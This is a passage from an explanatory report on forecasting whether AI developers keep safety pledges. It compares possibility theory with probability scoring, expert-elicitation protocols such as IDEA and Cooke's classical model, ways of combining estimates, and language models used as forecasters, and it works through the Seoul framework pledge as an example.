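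A possibility distribution can't represent a probability of exactly 0.5 for a yes/no event, which is what the expert gives if she says the share is equally likely to be above or below 65%. When experts provide a median like this, Dubois and Prade suggest a more general tool called a belief function. They also note that one consistent expert's ranges will usually fit inside one another, but ranges from several experts often won't.

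### The argument from scoring

The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that nobody should use possibility theory for uncertainty. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty, and challenges anyone to find something another method can do that probability can't do better. His main argument, first published in 1982, uses scoring rules, and Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, restate it as a game.

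A person gives a number to each of several events. When the outcomes are known, she gets a penalty for each number, depending on whether the event happened, and the penalties are added up. Her numbers are inadmissible if another set would have given a lower total whatever happened, since choosing numbers that are certain to do worse would be foolish. The Brier score is one such penalty, but the argument allows many others.

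Suppose she knows nothing about the roadmap and gives "on time" and "not on time" a possibility of 1 each. Whichever happens, her total under the Brier score is $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$. Probabilities of 0.5 each would have given her a total of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ in either case, so her possibilities are certain to score worse.

Lindley proved that admissible numbers are always either probabilities or disguised probabilities, which a fixed formula can convert back. If $f(x,1)$ is the penalty for announcing $x$ when the event happens and $f(x,0)$ is the penalty when it doesn't, the formula is

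$$P_f(x) = \frac{f'(x,0)}{f'(x,0) - f'(x,1)},$$

where the dash means the rate of change as $x$ increases. For the Brier score, $f'(x,0) = 2x$ and $f'(x,1) = 2(x-1)$, so $P_f(x) = x$ and the numbers have to be probabilities already. Another penalty rule might lead people to announce the square of each probability, but the probability is still there to recover.

No such formula can turn the possibilities in the six-pledge table into consistent probabilities. "Kept on time" and "kept on time, late or in part" both have a possibility of 1, so any formula would give them the same probability, and their opposites would then need equal probabilities too. But the opposites have possibilities of 0.89 and 0.56, so a formula that gives higher numbers higher probabilities would give them different probabilities.

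### Replies to Lindley

Goodman and colleagues reply that the result depends on adding the penalties. They give an example with three events in which the total is the product of two penalties plus the third, and show that the numbers admissible under this total can't all be converted into probabilities. Their reply is correct but of little help to forecasters, because the Brier score adds penalties, and multiplying them would let a perfect forecast of one event cancel the penalty for a terrible forecast of another.

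They concede that possibility measures of Zadeh's kind are inadmissible when penalties are added together, but show that some of them are limits of admissible measures. They replace the maximum of two possibilities $x$ and $y$ with $(x^r + y^r)^{1/r}$, capped at 1. With 0.3 and 0.2, this gives 0.5 when $r$ is 1, 0.36 when it is 2, and almost exactly the maximum of 0.3 when it is 10. The proof requires either that the possibilities add up to at most 1 or that the highest is below 1. Dubois and Prade require one possibility to equal 1, which rules out the second condition and satisfies the first only when the forecaster is certain of the outcome. The result therefore doesn't justify treating possibility as an upper bound on probability.

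A better reply is that the game misrepresents what the forecaster meant. On the stricter reading, a possibility of 1 for "on time" is one end of an interval, but the game scores it as a best estimate. Walley would also reject the game's requirement that she give a single number for each event. He does, however, find many of the rules of fuzzy logic arbitrary, and prefers a broader theory of upper and lower probabilities that could express "between 40% and 60%".

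A drawback of this reply is that intervals are hard to score. The Brier score is a single number, changes smoothly with the forecast and rewards honesty. The thesis *Proper scoring rules in epistemic decision theory* (2020) explains that no score for imprecise beliefs can have all three properties. It recommends giving up the single number and comparing forecasts on one criterion first, then on another. Without an agreed score, it is harder to tell whether a forecaster's intervals are any good, since a forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 1" is never wrong.

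Dubois and Prade describe a compromise, in which a person thinks in possibilities but converts them into probabilities when she has to bet. For the rescaled possibilities of 1, 0.89 and 0.56, the conversion splits the total into layers. The top 0.11 belongs to "kept on time" alone, the next 0.33 is shared equally with "late or partial", and the last 0.56 is shared equally among all three outcomes:

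$$P(\text{kept on time}) = 0.11 + \frac{0.33}{2} + \frac{0.56}{3} \approx 0.46.$$

The other two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.19. Anyone can score these like ordinary forecasts. This compromise therefore accepts Lindley's conclusion for published forecasts but not for the beliefs behind them. It also brings back the problem of counting equal cases, because the odds for someone who knows nothing about the roadmap would depend on how she listed the outcomes.

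Philosophers still disagree about how much arguments like Lindley's prove. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss explains that the versions he considers assume that a person whose beliefs are probabilities never expects any other set of beliefs to be more accurate. Critics can object that this assumption favours probabilities from the start, because it doesn't extend to other kinds of belief. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends Lindley's argument to several non-classical logics and finds that beliefs still need a probability-like structure. But every statement in those logics has a final value of either 0 or 1, so the extension doesn't settle how to treat an event that is true to degree 0.6.

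Lindley's argument against possibility distributions is strong enough in practice for a yes/no question about a pledge. The question will resolve, someone will probably score the forecast, and a possibility distribution can't express a moderate range of probabilities. His argument is weaker against using possibilities to record an expert's incomplete ranges before anyone turns them into a forecast.

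It is unclear whether anyone has published a forecast of an AI governance event as a possibility distribution. In related research on bias in AI hiring tools, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists possibility theory among the ways to describe uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, but uses interval probabilities for simplicity. In its example, an evaluator judges the chance that a model gives inaccurate information to be between 25% and 50%, which means at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as heads in one. A possibility distribution couldn't express that range, because the range it gives for an event's probability must start at 0 or end at 1.

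## Asking experts and forecasters

Forecasters use their own judgement to pick a reference class, rate how similar two pledges are, or place a probability between 25% and 50%. Expert elicitation treats such judgements as the main evidence. It is most useful when past cases are scarce. For example, few companies have reached one of their own danger thresholds.

Safety cases can depend on forecasts of what a company will do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine one for the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One step in the argument is that the developer will take the system offline within a day if that claim stops being true. Testing the AI model cannot establish this, because it depends on whether the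 company's executives would give up the revenue.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe a procedure that works like this for the probability of an event:

1. A facilitator recruits a varied group and gives everyone the same question. Each member researches it alone, then privately writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best estimate. The best estimate comes last so that the other two numbers don't cluster around it.
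2. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates. Members compare their reasons and evidence, and sort out any differences in how they read the question.
3. Each member privately makes a second set of estimates.
4. The facilitator combines the second set with a formula, often a simple average. Nobody has to agree with anybody else.

Here is how three invented people might answer the question about taking a system offline.

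| Panel member (invented) | First range | First best estimate | Second best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former security engineer at an AI company | 75–97% | 90% | 80% |
| Technology lawyer | 20–70% | 45% | 40% |
| Academic who studies corporate pledges | 1–20% | 5% | 10% |

During the discussion, the engineer and the academic discover that they have been answering different questions. The engineer counted the day from when executives accept that the system is unsafe, and the academic counted it from when the system becomes unsafe, even if nobody has noticed. The facilitator rewrites the question so that the day begins when the company's monitoring team reports the problem. The engineer's estimate then falls and the academic's rises, but they remain far apart because the two disagree about how executives would react to losing revenue. Averaging their first estimates would have mixed this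 real disagreement with a misunderstanding.

The older Delphi method also collects estimates in rounds, but the experts stay anonymous and communicate only through a facilitator, who passes on their answers and sometimes their reasons. Delphi's inventors wanted the experts to reach a consensus, though many later users don't insist on one. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, warn that estimates can converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. They designed IDEA to keep the private estimates but let the experts talk to each other.

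Evidence for IDEA comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. In it, 150 people used IDEA in groups of about ten to forecast 155 events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Ocalan by a certain date. Most participants had better Brier scores after the discussion than before it. But no comparison group made two estimates without a discussion, so thinking about the question twice may account for some or all of the improvement. People who posted more comments and shared more material also scored better, although this may be because diligent people both post more and forecast more carefully.

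Among participants who answered at least 20 questions, those who expressed more confidence by giving narrower probability ranges were not reliably more accurate. The meaning of a range is also unclear for a one-off event, because nobody can check whether the "true" probability fell inside it. The main purpose of asking for a range is to make people think harder about their best estimate.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on quantities instead of events. They asked 76 people in eight groups to forecast 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individual members, and the second round improved the estimates further.

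AI risk researchers have also started to use the protocol. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. For example, they ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one stage of an attack if it had a model that could solve coding tasks up to a certain difficulty. To check whether one of their expert reviewers was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, in a field he knew well, but the check takes little effort and anyone who runs a panel on AI pledges could copy it.

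### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives every panel member equal weight, although some are probably better forecasters than others. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions. Their method, known as the classical model, has four steps.

1. An analyst writes perhaps ten test questions about quantities in the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will learn them soon.
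2. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the quantity has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. The analyst scores each expert's answers for statistical accuracy and for informativeness, which is higher when her ranges are narrower.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a threshold, and weights the rest in proportion to their products.

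To measure statistical accuracy, the analyst uses the four bands that an expert's three numbers create. If her probabilities are right, the true answers should fall in these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Write $p_i$ for these expected shares, $s_i$ for the shares that actually occurred and $n$ for the number of test questions. The mismatch is

$$2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

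The accuracy score is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. (The mismatch approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions. One of the true answers is below Anna's lowest number, four are in each of her middle bands, and one is above her highest number. Her mismatch is 0.89 and her accuracy score is 0.83. Ben gives narrower ranges. Three of the true answers are below his lowest number, two are in each middle band, and three are above his highest number, so his mismatch is 15.0 and his score is 0.002. The method penalises overconfidence so severely that Anna gets more than 99% of the weight even if Ben's narrower ranges make his answers twice as informative as hers.

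Overconfidence and similar errors are common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The main evidence for performance weights comes from professional studies on subjects such as volcanoes, food safety and ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 of these studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33. But that comparison used the same questions to set and judge the weights, which favours performance weights.

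It is fairer to set the weights with some of the questions and test them on the others. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 such results would be about 0.1%. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

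Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and then forecast the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of his 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to larger collections and found a significant advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies, but no significant difference across a set of 40.

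Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and they use a coin to explain why. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of tails drops to

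$$\frac{4}{5}\times 0.2 + \frac{1}{5}\times 0.8 = 0.32,$$

just when the analyst uses it to forecast a tail. Leaving out a head causes the same error in the other direction. The leave-one-out test on the six invented pledges had a similar problem.

The objection is sound, but if there are ten test questions, testing on a fifth of them makes each comparison depend on only two answers. Averaging over all 45 ways of choosing those two makes the result steadier but adds no new answers.

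How to compare the two weightings is also open to dispute. Across the 49 studies, average statistical accuracy on held-out questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both figures are respectable, since a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights won overall because their ranges were much narrower, but someone who mainly wants to avoid being wrong could reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke invented the performance-weighting method and co-wrote both reviews, which use its own scoring system to evaluate it.

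Two other results support performance weights without relying on that combined score. Eggstaff and colleagues repeated the held-out test on 62 older studies, using every possible split, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. Differences in skill were much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts were better than others.

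Almost all this evidence concerns quantities, whereas whether a pledge is kept is a yes/no question. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that measuring skill at yes/no forecasts takes many more test questions, because each outcome reveals little about the forecaster. In one small test on events, from the IDEA tournament in 2013–14, applying Cooke's weights to the best group improved its score slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them.

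For a yes/no question about a pledge, weighting the experts equally is the sensible default unless the panel has a long record. An analyst who wants to use Cooke's method could ask about quantities instead, such as how many signatories will publish a document on time or how many days late each one will be. Ten such test questions might be enough to identify the overconfident experts, although someone who is good at estimating delays may not be good at forecasting whether a company will comply.

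### Combining 10%, 40% and 80%

After the discussion, the three invented panel members gave probabilities of 10%, 40% and 80% that the developer would take its system offline within a day. Their simple average is about 43%.

The main alternative averages the odds. A probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so the three estimates have odds of 1/9, 2/3 and 4. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

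$$\left(\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{2}{3}\times 4\right)^{1/3} = \left(\frac{8}{27}\right)^{1/3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Odds of 2/3 correspond to a probability of 40%. Some papers describe the method as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives the same answer.

The choice hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when somebody gives an extreme probability. If the academic says 1% instead of 10%, the simple average falls only to 40%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls to 23%, because 1% is a far stronger claim than 10% on the odds scale. The larger drop is useful if she has seen an internal memo, but harmful if she is merely stubborn. With the geometric mean, a single answer of 0% would make the combined forecast 0% whatever the others said, so analysts replace zeros with small positive numbers. The median would be 40% in all these cases, because it ignores how extreme the outer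 estimates are.

Earlier studies found that averaging log odds did better than simpler methods. Hanea and colleagues (2021) compared it with many other methods on three sets of forecasts. Some methods gave more weight to people who offered more distinct reasons, changed their minds after discussion or gave narrower ranges. Most of the methods beat the simple average and the median, but most were very close in accuracy. With a panel of three to ten people, choosing the panel and the question well probably matters more than choosing the formula.

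Both kinds of average can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, each sees a separate piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%, so the average is also 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who saw all three would arrive at 93%, or odds of $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$. If all three had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right. Real panels are somewhere in between, so some analysts push the average away from 50%, which they call extremising. The formula that Hanea and colleagues used for one dataset turns 60% into about 77%. They could choose how far to push the average because they already knew the outcomes, but someone forecasting a new pledge doesn't know whether it will be kept.

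When experts give ranges for a quantity, it is better to average the probabilities they give to each possible number than to average the ends of their ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that no more than one company will miss a deadline, and another is 90% sure that 10 or 11 will, averaging the ends gives about 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their averaged probability distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors about 1.5 times as large as averaging the distributions.

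### Who could know?

No formula helps if nobody on the panel knows much about the answer. The people who know most about whether a developer would shut down its system are its own staff. They know who can give the order, whether anyone has rehearsed it and what it would cost. They also have the strongest reasons to give a reassuring answer, because they write the safety case to get the system released. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, where people tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. Even an honest chief executive may not know whether she would order a shutdown when the decision came.

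Scoring insiders' forecasts doesn't ensure that they are honest, because the Brier score rewards honesty only to the extent that forecasters care about their scores. An employee who publicly gives her company a 40% chance of keeping its promise could lose far more at work than she gains from a better score.

Outsiders have less at stake than company staff, but they also know less. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that there is no reliable way to confirm whether an AI system has crossed a developer's danger threshold. Outsiders may therefore not know that the day allowed for taking the system offline has begun. They have to rely on companies' past behavior or their general opinion of companies, and a watchdog's staff may expect failure as readily as the company's staff expect success.

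Barrett and colleagues recommend pairing the developer's team with critics whose job is to find flaws. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution largely cancel out. Averaging the two sides' probabilities cancels their biases only if the biases are about the same size. If the evidence supports 40%, but an insider says 80% and a critic says 20%, the average is 50%, which is still too high. The two sides also can't correct for something neither of them knows.

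Critics are more useful for finding particular mistakes. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. For the shutdown claim, a critic might question what a successful emergency drill proves. Suppose the panel gives the claim a 40% chance before the drill. A company that really would shut down its system has a 95% chance of passing the drill, and one that wouldn't has an 80% chance, because drills cost no customers. After a pass, the probability is

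$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.80} \approx 0.44.$$

The drill shows that staff know how to shut the system down, but it gives little evidence about whether executives would tell them to. Better evidence would be a past case in which the company gave up revenue for safety, or a rule that lets someone without a stake in sales order a shutdown.

Uncertainty about one step can undermine a whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if an argument has seven independent components that must all hold, each needs about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. If one component has a probability of 40%, the probability of the whole argument can't exceed 40%, however strong the other six are.

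Mengesha and colleagues conclude, more radically, that governments should plan for AI crises without estimating how likely they are. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. They would list many different crises, ask which government powers and skills would help in each, and invest first in those that help in many of them or protect against the worst.

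This makes sense for a government deciding whether to train an emergency team, but it is less helpful to an official deciding whether one company's promise is reliable enough to do without a backup. It also relies on expert judgement, because somebody has to rate how well each power would work in each crisis. In their trial run, the researchers rated 13 of 65 powers and skills themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they treat the resulting ranking as provisional.

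### Track records on policy and company conduct

The best evidence of how well someone forecasts AI pledges would be their record of forecasting AI policy and company conduct, but the public records are short.

Many of the relevant questions on the forecasting site Metaculus have distant deadlines. In *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, the user sandman (2025) asks whether a developer will release one of the most advanced models that year without outside tests for dangerous capabilities. The question is due to resolve in January 2030. In October 2025 the site showed a 60% chance, with 49 people forecasting. Forecasters on the site at the time also gave a 25% chance that the US federal government would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and a 10% chance that it would have a formal veto over the release of advanced models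 before 2028.

Forecasters who answer 60% may still expect most models to get outside tests, because the question resolves as yes if even one model goes without them. If developers release ten such models in 2029, and each has the same independent chance of skipping the tests, a 9% chance for each gives a 60% chance that at least one skips them. The 60% therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of AI companies.

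A survey about 2025 has produced some results that can be scored. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that 421 people answered questions about that year. Four of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models, with one question for each of four risk areas. The outcomes depend partly on OpenAI's conduct, because it decides what to test and how to rate the results, but they also depend heavily on what the models can do.

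The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier score is

$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework and the organisers voided the question. If they had counted it as a no, the score would have been 0.23. The treatment of one withdrawn category therefore decides whether the forecasters did better or worse than a coin flip. Three ratings by one company, all affected by the same improvements in AI, can't show whether forecasters are good at predicting company conduct.

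The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Through the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Ten of those were graded in the 2026 edition, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

| Forecasts | Graded | Outcomes | Brier score |
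|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raising its own risk ratings (survey medians) | 3, plus 1 void | 3 yes | 0.26 |
| State of AI Report on policy, to July 2026 | 6 | 3 hits, 2 partial, 1 miss | None |
| State of AI Report on safety, to July 2026 | 3 | 2 hits, 1 miss | None |
| State of AI Report on geopolitics, to July 2026 | 4 | 1 hit, 1 partial, 2 misses | None |
| State of AI Report on all subjects, to July 2026 | 59 | 31 hits, 8 partial, 20 misses | None |

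The State of AI predictions have no Brier scores because they came without probabilities. Their 53% hit rate also doesn't show how much skill they took. State of AI says it chooses unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A 53% hit rate is impressive if such events normally happen 15% of the time, but no better than chance if they happen half the time. Nobody has published the base rate for comparable events that State of AI didn't predict.

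The authors also grade their own predictions and publish a reason for each grade, so readers can check them. Their success rate on the ten latest depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. It is 20% if partial hits get no credit, 45% with half credit, and 70% with full credit.

The samples for policy, safety and geopolitics are far too small to compare. With half credit for partial hits, the six policy predictions score 67%, but changing one hit to a miss would reduce that to 50%. Three full hits out of six are compatible with a long-run hit rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The authors think they predict technology and its builders better than governments and dealmakers. That may be true, but these results can't establish it.

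Forecasts of AI capabilities have done better, at least in Epoch AI's survey. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and the result was 80.9%. They were further off on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion.

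Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting whether pledges are kept. Benchmark scores usually follow a trend that forecasters can extend, and many companies are trying to raise them. Whether one company publishes a document or shuts down a system can depend on a few executives and a single meeting. If a forecaster has even a short record of predicting company decisions, it should therefore count for more than her record on capabilities.

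### AI models as forecasters

Panels of people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing some or all of the experts with language models. Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and asked it for a probability. They then gave every copy a summary of the answers and asked again, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. They gave the most weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

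The researchers first tried the method on 100 Metaculus questions posted after the model's training data ended. The model's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts, even though the humans had seen months of later news. However, the model's probabilities were also closer to 50%, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Many of the largest disagreements between the model and the humans were about shifting political alliances and decisions inside organisations, and most pledges depend on decisions of that kind.

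Barrett and colleagues then asked about possible flaws in the cyber safety case. One objection was that developers have reasons not to shut down their systems. The method gave a 67% probability that this objection holds, with a standard deviation of 6 points over ten runs of the same procedure. That spread shows that the method gives similar answers each time, but not that the answers are right. Seven of the eight objections got between 62% and 73%, which suggests that the model may not have distinguished much between them. The 67% is also not the probability that a developer would fail to act within a day, since a company with a reason to keep its system running could still switch it off.

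Fifty copies of one model are also nothing like fifty independent experts, because they learned from the same data. If the errors of $n$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, their simple average is about as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With an invented correlation of 0.8, fifty copies are worth about 1.2 forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7. Assigning roles such as "economist" may reduce the correlation a little, but a role doesn't give a model any new facts. Someone who adds a model to a human panel should therefore count all its copies as a single member. Murray and colleagues likewise use models as additional estimators alongside human experts, and compare the two sets of answers.

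Changing the prompt seems to do little to improve language models' forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 yes/no questions about events in December 2024. The plain prompt asked only for a probability. Others added advice from research on human forecasters, such as starting from the historical frequency of similar events. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

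| Prompt | Change in Brier score from the plain prompt (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start with the base rate | −0.011 |
| Consider multiple reference classes | −0.004 |
| Reason like a Bayesian | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Asking the models to consider several reference classes made almost no difference. After correcting for the number of prompts tested, none of the improvements was statistically significant, but two prompts clearly made forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt produced forecasts that were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt, so the forecasts became more extreme although the models had no more information. This doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because asking the models to reason step by step also made forecasts more extreme and may have made them slightly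 more accurate. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the best prompts and added two early reasoning models, but no prompt reliably improved the forecasts.

Comparing reference classes may still help forecasters. Many of the questions were about short-term changes, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Most sensible reference classes for such a question give a rate near 50%, so considering several adds little. For a pledge, the rates can range from 38% to 100%, so the choice of class matters much more. The models were also all from 2024, and developers have since released far stronger ones. To find out whether the advice helps with pledges, someone would have to give current models a set of pledges with deadlines after their training data ends, include the instruction to compare reference classes for half of them, and score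 both sets of forecasts.

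## The methods applied to two AI governance events

Sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge with the same deadline, and anyone can now look up what they did, so a forecaster can use it to score the methods that rely on past cases. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are due to start on 2 December 2027, so she can't score a forecast of them yet and can only see how far the methods disagree and decide which to believe.

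### Who would publish a framework after Seoul?

The question for each company is whether it had published a safety framework by the end of February 2025. The Paris summit opened on the 10th, so this allows for a little lateness. METR's list from March 2025 gives these outcomes:

| | Published | Did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
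| Other signatories | Cohere, G42, Naver, xAI (a draft) | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Suppose the forecaster treats the White House scores, loosely, as chances of keeping a pledge. The simplest forecast gives every company the overall average of 53%. It is 0.47 too low for the ten that published and 0.53 too high for the six that didn't, so its Brier score is

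$$\frac{10 \times 0.47^2 + 6 \times 0.53^2}{16} \approx 0.243.$$

That is barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. A split forecast gives Forum members their own average of 74% and everyone else 41%:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.26^2 + 4 \times 0.59^2 + 6 \times 0.41^2}{16} \approx 0.175.$$

The improvement comes from separating the two groups, and the exact percentages matter much less. Even a forecaster who knew that 62.5% of the companies would publish, and gave that probability to all sixteen, would have scored 0.234. A forecaster who gave each company its group's true rate (100% or 40%) would have scored 0.15.

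Similarity weighting falls between the two. The formula works for scores between 0 and 1 as well as for yes/no outcomes, so the past cases can be the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored. Nine of them also signed the Seoul pledge. Suppose a company's own record gets a similarity of 1, the record of another company with the same Forum status gets 0.5, and any other record gets 0.1. OpenAI's own score is 0.833, the other five members' scores add up to 3.633, and the ten non-members' scores add up to 4.067, so its forecast is

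$$\frac{1 \times 0.833 + 0.5 \times 3.633 + 0.1 \times 4.067}{1 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10} \approx 0.68.$$

The other members get 66% to 68%, and the non-members all get about 44%, including the seven companies with no White House record. The Brier score is 0.192, which is worse than the split's because the ten non-members lower the members' forecasts, even at a similarity of 0.1 each. If that similarity were zero, the forecasts would be almost the same as the split's.

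The ranking doesn't depend on how strictly one judges the frameworks:

| What counts as success | Successes | 53% for all | Similarity-weighted | 74% or 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework, including xAI's draft | 10 of 16 | 0.243 | 0.192 | 0.175 |
| The same, without xAI's draft | 9 of 16 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 |
| The same as the first row, plus IBM's summary and Samsung's device framework | 12 of 16 | 0.236 | 0.206 | 0.198 |
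| Had conditions for halting development, as of December 2025 | 6 of 16 | 0.258 | 0.191 | 0.172 |
| Published a framework, among companies that had none when they signed | 7 of 13 | 0.249 | 0.212 | 0.200 |

All these scores benefit from hindsight. Wang and colleagues published their results months after the Seoul deadline, so nobody could have used them at the time. Splitting by Forum membership also seems natural largely because their paper shows how well it divides the scores.

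The two sets of outcomes also overlap. All six Forum members are in both, and the White House scorers read safety frameworks among other documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published theirs before the scoring ended, so their scores may be higher partly because of the frameworks those scores are used to predict. When these three companies are removed, as in the last row of the table, the split's lead over the flat forecast shrinks from 0.068 to 0.048. The standard error is about 0.034 even if the companies are independent, so luck could explain the remaining lead.

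In May 2024, a forecaster could have checked which companies already had a framework. Giving those three 99% and the other thirteen 53% scores 0.202, which achieves more than half of the improvement from splitting the companies by Forum membership and requires visiting only three websites. She could also have guessed that membership would matter. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum that month, and it was advising its members on frameworks of this kind. Giving the three companies 99%, the other Forum members 74% and the remaining companies 41% lowers the score to 0.163, though the 74% and 41% still come from data she didn't have.

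It is unclear whether anyone published a probability for the Seoul deadline in advance. The nearest question seems to be Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit*, which drew 43 forecasters and resolved as no. It concerned whether institutions at an earlier summit would make meaningful commitments, and a good record on that would be weak evidence about whether companies keep their commitments. Without a human forecast for the Seoul deadline, the methods can be compared only with each other and with the coin flip.

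### A pledge to pause, one step at a time

For a pledge to pause, a forecaster can multiply the chance that it is still in force by the chance that the company then acts, as described earlier, but only if she assumes that the condition arises. Over a fixed period, such as the next two years, the condition needs its own factor, because somebody has to declare that the trigger has been met. The chance of a pause under the pledge is then

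$$P(\text{in force}) \times P(\text{trigger declared} \mid \text{in force}) \times P(\text{company complies} \mid \text{both}).$$

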